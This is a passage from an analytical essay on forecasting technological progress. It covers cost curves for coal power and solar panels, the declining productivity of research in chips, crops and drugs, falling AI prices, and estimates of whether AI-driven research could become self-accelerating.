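The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent. In real designs some components have many connections and others have few, so they improve at different rates. A component can improve when an inventor changes it directly or when a change elsewhere affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The slowest component eventually accounts for most of the cost, so it determines how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such component, cost stays flat for long periods and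 then drops suddenly, but if many are equally slow, the drops average out and progress looks smooth.

This would explain why the curve has the same shape across technologies but different numbers. But McNerney and colleagues support the theory with mathematics and simulations rather than real products. They propose counting the connections in actual designs and comparing the results with historical exponents. There is no independent measure of γ, however, so an analyst could explain any mismatch by adjusting it. Nobody records attempts either, so researchers would have to use a substitute such as cumulative production, research spending or time. The theory therefore can't be used to decide between Wright's and Moore's laws. It also assumes that inventors pick changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, unlike real engineers.

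*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) attributes differences in yearly improvement rates, which range from 3% to 65%, to the connections between a technology's components and to how its performance changes with size. In one case it cites, doubling the size of a blast furnace cut its cost by about 40%. A technology whose performance responds strongly to changes in size can improve faster from the same ideas.

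Basnet and Magee also draw on work by Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power can't be as modular as chips that process information. Parts that transmit power have to match each other, and they produce side effects such as waste heat or, in batteries, corroding electrodes. Engineers spend much of their effort on these side effects. This is a plausible reason for batteries to improve more slowly than chips, but it was proposed after the fact. Basnet and Magee call for independent tests of their model's predictions.

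### Solar panels and coal-fired electricity

The cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States fell for decades and then rose. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs this cost from 1882 to 2006 as the sum of fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance. After adjusting for inflation, the cost fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57% by 2006. If it had kept falling at its average rate from 1902 to 1970, it would have been about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2006, less than a fifth of the actual cost of about 4.9 cents.

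More than half of the early fall in the cost of electricity came from higher efficiency, as power stations extracted more electricity from each tonne of coal. The earliest stations turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and it stayed there for half a century because the remaining gains were small and expensive. Another quarter of the fall came from running the stations for more hours, which is limited by the number of hours in a year. After 1970 the cost of electricity rose, mostly because new stations became more expensive to build, partly due to pollution controls.

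The price of coal had no long-term trend. Coal is a traded commodity, and McNerney and colleagues argue that its price should behave like a random walk, because traders would exploit any predictable rise or fall. Fuel therefore puts a floor under the cost of the electricity. Suppose that fuel costs a constant 2.5 cents and everything else starts at 2.5 cents and falls by 8% a year:

| Years from now | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
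|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost (cents) | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Forecast from the initial 4% decline | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The floor corresponds to the irreducible loss in the scaling law for language models, and a forecast that omits either one will be too optimistic. The floor for coal power also changes over time. Higher coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64% between 1968 and 1978.

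Solar panels need no fuel, so they have no comparable cost floor. According to Farmer and Lafond, their price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. But a solar power system also needs mounting, wiring and installation, which have become cheaper more slowly, and storage adds to the cost when solar provides a large share of the electricity. The slower parts make up a growing share of the total cost, so a forecast for panels will overstate how quickly solar electricity gets cheaper.

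### Checking forecasts against later prices

Hindcasts use data that the researchers already had, so later outcomes are a better test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts for six energy technologies, made by experts and by models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. All of these methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

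Farmer and Lafond found a slight error in the opposite direction. In their hindcasts, progress more than a decade ahead tended to be slower than predicted. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Six energy technologies can all do better than expected in the same period if governments support them or materials become cheaper, so they count as fewer than six independent tests. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies cover a much wider range, but many are chemicals with records that end around 1970.

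The solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues allows another rough check. Their figures for 2020 and 2030 imply a cost of about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for home panels in 2014. They estimated that industrial-scale solar costs about two-thirds as much, or about 8 cents. Farmer and Lafond report a record low bid of 6 cents in 2014 for a plant in Dubai. A record bid from a very sunny place should be below average, so this is consistent with the forecast but only a weak test of it.

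A small revision to the trend can also change a forecast more than the choice of law does. Lafond and colleagues used 41 years of solar prices, compared with 34 in the earlier study, and estimated that prices fell by about 11% a year instead of 10%. This lowers the median forecast for 2030, made from the 2013 price, from about 15 cents per watt to 10.

### The price of a fixed AI capability

The same method can describe AI if we hold the capability constant and track its price. For example, an analyst could choose a benchmark score that GPT-4 reached in 2023 and record what the cheapest model with that score costs each year. The benchmark remains useful after new models' scores stop rising, because the price of reaching the chosen score can keep falling.

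Published estimates of the decline differ widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is a 50-fold fall per year in the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Even the lowest of these is much faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's data:

| | Fall in one year | Fall in three years |
|---|---|---|
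| Transistors | 1.6× | 4.5× |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3× | 12× |
| AI, Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10× | 125–1,000× |
| AI, Epoch AI | 50× | 125,000× |

Part of the gap between the two AI estimates may come from the unit of measurement. Users want a finished task, and models differ in how many tokens they need to complete one. If the price per token falls 50-fold but a reasoning model uses ten times as many tokens, the task becomes only five times cheaper. In solar power, price per task corresponds roughly to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and price per token to the cost of a panel.

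Prices can also move separately from costs, because a company can cut its prices by accepting a lower profit or even a loss, which can't continue for long. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can both lower the underlying cost, and a price trend doesn't show which did. The first years of a technology may not be typical either. Farmer and Lafond's solar figures imply a fall of about 16% a year from 1956 to 1980, compared with 10% afterwards.

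The biggest problem is that the record is so short. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by March 2026 a series for its level of ability had only three yearly changes. When K also has to be estimated from the data, Farmer and Lafond's error formula includes an extra factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.07 for 33 yearly changes, 2 for five and 3 for four. For three it is infinite, so three changes are too few to give a useful estimate of the average squared error.

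Collecting prices every month would improve the estimate of volatility but not of the trend, because the estimated trend in a random walk depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them. Adding benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because one cheap new model can lower the price on all of them at once.

The volatility could instead come from other technologies, using the relation between speed and volatility. This means extending it well beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data. For a fivefold yearly fall, Farmer and Lafond's two versions of the relation give a K of 0.71 or 1.24. About two-thirds of outcomes should then fall in these ranges:

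| Forecast after three years of data | Central estimate | K = 0.71 | K = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 5× cheaper | 2–11× | 1.2–21× |
| Three years ahead | 125× cheaper | 22–720× | 6–2,600× |

These ranges are probably too narrow because they assume that shocks don't carry over from one year to the next. They also imply that three years of data can't reliably distinguish a fivefold yearly fall from a tenfold one. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between a fivefold fall and a 50-fold one, so the two estimates probably measure different things.

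Wright's law is even harder to apply to AI, because an analyst would need the total amount of work that every company's models have done, perhaps measured in tokens. If use has grown exponentially while prices fell, the two laws will fit equally well, as they did for most manufactured goods.

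## Chips, crops and drugs: progress against research effort

Moore's law and Wright's law both leave out the people who find the improvements. Economists who study growth usually include them through an idea production function, which relates the speed of progress to research effort and to how far the technology has already come:

growth = a·S^λ·A^(−β)

Growth is the technology's yearly rate of improvement, S is research effort, A is the level of the technology (such as the number of transistors on a chip), and a is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps straight away. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only 41%, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β = 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. If β = 1, every doubling of A halves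 the growth that the same researchers produce.

Suppose that λ and β are both 1 and that the technology starts out improving by 10% a year:

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth if effort stays constant | 10% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Effort needed to keep growth at 10% | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |

The technology's growth rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. The ratio λ/β, the return to research, is therefore the long-run percentage improvement from 1% more effort. If the ratio is 0.5, effort has to grow by 20% a year to keep the technology improving by 10% a year. Whitfill and colleagues used the same formula to forecast time horizons, with experimental compute in place of researchers.

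### Chips, crops and deaths from disease

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), and a 2017 working paper of the same title details the data. The paper measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. This partly adjusts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. The paper then calculates research productivity by dividing each technology's growth by this effort.

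For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. For crops, the paper compares yields on American farms with public and private research on seeds, then repeats the calculation after adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

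Medicine needed other measures. For cancer and heart disease, they used the years of life saved by falling death rates as the outcome, and the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease as the effort. The main results are:

| Outcome | Period | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | 0.2 |
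| Corn yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23× | 52× | 7.2 |
| Corn yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5× | 12× | 4.5 |
| Wheat yield, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6× | 12× | 6.8 |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7× | none (a rise) | −0.9 |
| Cancer deaths, per trial | 1975–2006 | 14× | 5× | |
| Heart disease deaths, per trial | 1968–2011 | 24× | 25× | |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | 3.4 |

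Research productivity fell by about 7% a year in chips, faster than in the economy as a whole, but chips still have the lowest β in the table apart from cotton, where research productivity rose. β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly improvement, and chips improved by 35% a year, so their β is 0.2 (7/35). Making a chip 1% better raises the effort needed for further growth by only 0.2%, compared with about 7% for corn. Chip research became less productive so quickly because the industry kept expanding it and so went through the available improvements faster. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies were willing to pay for the extra research because so many other industries use computers.

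The value of β also depends on how we measure the technology. Halving the width of a chip's components fits about four times as many in the same area. If we measured progress by width instead of by the number of transistors, A would grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale and β would be 0.4. Small differences in β between fields therefore have little significance, though 0.4 is still far below the values for corn and wheat.

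Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Its productivity then fell from more than eight years of life saved per trial, for every 100,000 people, to just over one by 2006. A single β can't describe both periods, because progress got easier in the first and harder in the second.

### New drugs per dollar

Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

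Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States showed very little trend, while research effort rose ninefold. Productivity fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, halving about every 11 years. Their figure differs from Scannell's partly because they adjusted for wages, which have risen faster than prices.

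The decline then reversed. By 2014, productivity was a factor of five below its 1970 level, so it had more than doubled in seven years. That is a short period, and 2014 had one of the highest numbers of approvals in the record, so the rise may have been temporary. Counting approvals also gives a minor drug the same weight as a major one.

### Did ideas really get harder to find?

The measured fall in research productivity depends on how effort is counted. A writer at Nintil, a research blog, noticed that the fall is far steeper when the calculation includes only Intel, and suggested that some companies might have become worse at research. With Intel alone, the fall is 347-fold. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the company's growth. Across the industry, the fall is still large, ranging from 8-fold to 26-fold depending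 on how much of each company's research counts as chip research.

Bloom and colleagues also assumed that λ = 1, so doubling effort should double growth. If λ were 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort should have increased growth only about fourfold. Growth didn't increase at all, so research still became harder, but by a factor of about four rather than 18. The medical figures have another weakness, because researchers who publish more papers or split their results into smaller papers would appear to be making more effort.

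The choice of outcome matters more. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth.

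Chip research became far more productive if we count transistors added instead of percentage growth. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors by about 3 million. The number added each year rose by the same factor, so the number added per researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Corn research became less productive by either measure. Even if yields doubled over the period, the bushels gained per unit of seed research fell by a factor of about 26. The drug figures already count approvals rather than percentage growth, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

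A third possibility is that ideas are as easy to find as ever but harder to turn into products and sales. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established companies may have shifted towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving their products much. This is a serious problem for their finding that research productivity fell by around 10% a year at listed American companies, because they measured progress by sales, market value, employment and sales per worker, which also depend on competition and demand. Transistor counts and crop yields are physical measures and don't have this problem. Drug counts fall in between because they include only drugs that passed trials and won approval. If trials became more expensive, approvals per dollar would fall even if scientists found promising molecules as easily as before.

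None of these comparisons shows how much faster progress would have been with more researchers. Chip research and transistor counts both grew at fairly steady rates, so a model based only on the date would fit the transistor counts just as well. The data also determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, β for chips would be 0.1 and the formula would fit equally well.

### Returns to research in software

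Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the return to research in several areas of software:

| Field | Return to research (λ/β) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 | |
| Computer vision | | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming | | 0.2–3.1 |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | | 1.3–6.9 |

A return of one is an important threshold if AI systems do the research. Suppose an improvement in software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes growth = a·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes further progress faster, but if λ is smaller, progress slows. Only the interval for logic puzzles lies entirely above one, and the estimate for chess, where the data were best, is below it. *What if automating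 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9.

Even the chess estimate is weak evidence that effort causes progress. The link between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for the effect of progress on effort. If fast progress attracts more contributors, the two will rise together even when the extra contributors achieve little. They also warn that dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of effort overestimates the return in chess, probably by a lot.

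The language-model training contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon provides some direct evidence on effort. METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, according to The Decoder. The contest had produced 82 improvements and a 33-fold gain in speed, equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which implies roughly 5,600 hours of work. Contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. We can't tell from this average whether later gains took more work than earlier ones, which we would need to know to estimate β.

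### Researchers and computers together

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared two ways of relating AI progress to computing power. One is a production function for the whole field, and the other is a scaling law for a single model:

| | Production function | Scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8 | Y = C^α′ |
| Computing input | Total US computing capacity (K) | Compute used to train one model (C) |
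| Researchers (L) | Included | Not included |
| Exponent on computing | 0.2 | 0.05–0.15 |
| Extra computing needed to double the outcome | 32× | 100× to 1 million× |

The exponents of the production function come from data on American research companies in general, not from a fit to the record of AI progress. About 80% of the value these companies produce goes to employees. In a competitive market this share should equal the exponent on labour, which leaves 0.2 for computing. Only the overall level of each curve was fitted. The curves were compared with six outcome measures, some going back five decades, and R² ranged from 0.66 for image recognition to 0.93 for patents.

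That is a good result for a formula with one fitted number per outcome measure, but all the series rise over time, so it isn't strong evidence for these exponents. Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that if computing capacity doubles every two years, K^0.2 doubles every ten years, which matches the growth in AI papers and patents. If K^0.2 explains all of that growth, the growing number of researchers contributed nothing to it. Their combined index of AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the formula predicts. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown, although the formula assumes it is constant.

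They see the similar exponents, 0.2 and about 0.1, as further support for their model. I would give the similarity little weight in a forecast, because doubling the outcome takes 32 times as much computing with an exponent of 0.2 and about a thousand times as much with 0.1. The exponents also describe different inputs and outcomes. The figure of 0.8 for labour probably doesn't apply to today's leading AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. By the same reasoning from cost shares, the exponent on labour would be about a third.

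### Can more researchers make up for limited compute?

Both exponents in a formula like K^0.2·L^0.8 stay fixed however unbalanced the inputs become. That assumption matters if AI systems greatly increase the supply of researchers while the computing power for experiments stays the same. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for the stages of software work. Above one, the inputs are substitutes, and below one, they are complements, so a shortage of either limits the total. With invented equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, research output would be:

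| Researchers, compared with today | 1× | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with an elasticity of 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| Output with an elasticity of 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, they found that the two are substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, they found that the two are complements.

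The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. More compute allows more experiments if researchers can test ideas on small models. But if they need to test ideas near full scale, and full-scale models grow as fast as the company's total compute, the number of useful experiments doesn't increase. The experiments with LSTMs and transformers suggest that scale sometimes matters, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models.

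Data from four companies over eleven years can't settle this, particularly since the companies' compute and staff grew together. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the replacement of human labour by AI, not limits on experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

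### Is AI already speeding itself up?

More capable AI can make AI research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and then to still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether this loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds one:

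- the return to research, λ/β
- the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency

The calculation assumes a return to research of one, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Its figure of 6.5 for the index points gained from better algorithms comes from a regression of index scores on training compute, and assumes that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. The product of these two numbers and the proportional rise in research effort per index point exceeds one only if that rise is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

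They based the actual effect on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Index scores had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Spread over those points, a fourfold gain comes to 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2–4% per point.

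Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56. If the three numbers stayed constant, the loop would make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.56)) as they would from growth in the other inputs alone. But the improvement would gradually slow if those inputs stopped growing.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers chosen:

| Assumption | Rise in effort needed per index point |
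|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, a higher estimate they cite | 7% |
| Effect of compute taken from the three Llama families | 25% |

With the faster algorithmic progress, the estimated 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The Llama figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of compute, because it comes from comparing models trained by the same method. The return of one may also be too high, because it comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the shortcut that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn against.

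AI's effect on research has also been growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, co-authors Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose".

Any acceleration could also be temporary if AI improves only some of the algorithms. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the computation, and AI almost eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that may pick the low-hanging apples very quickly but still be unable to reach the rest.

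### Trials, seasons and regulators

Software researchers can test an idea as soon as a computer is free. Drug developers and plant breeders often have to wait for trials or harvests, and more computing power does little to shorten the wait. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to go through trials and approval. If faster computers made the design instantaneous, the total would fall from ten years to eight. A breeder who needs eight generations to produce a new crop variety needs eight years at one harvest a year. A greenhouse that allows two harvests a year would halve that time, which is more than extra computing power could save.

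For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to appear first in software, mathematics and other areas where AI can check its own work quickly, and expect slower progress elsewhere. Better AI might still help there by choosing what to test. If it raised the share of drug candidates that pass their trials from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each drug would take just as long to test.

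Drug approvals in the United States showed very little trend from 1970 to 2015 while computing power rose by many orders of magnitude, so a regression of new drugs on computing power would give an estimated effect close to zero. Computing could still have been valuable if it made up for drugs becoming harder to find, but the regression would miss this. A more useful model of drug development would include the number of trials, how long they take and the share of candidates that pass, with computing power as one possible influence on that share.
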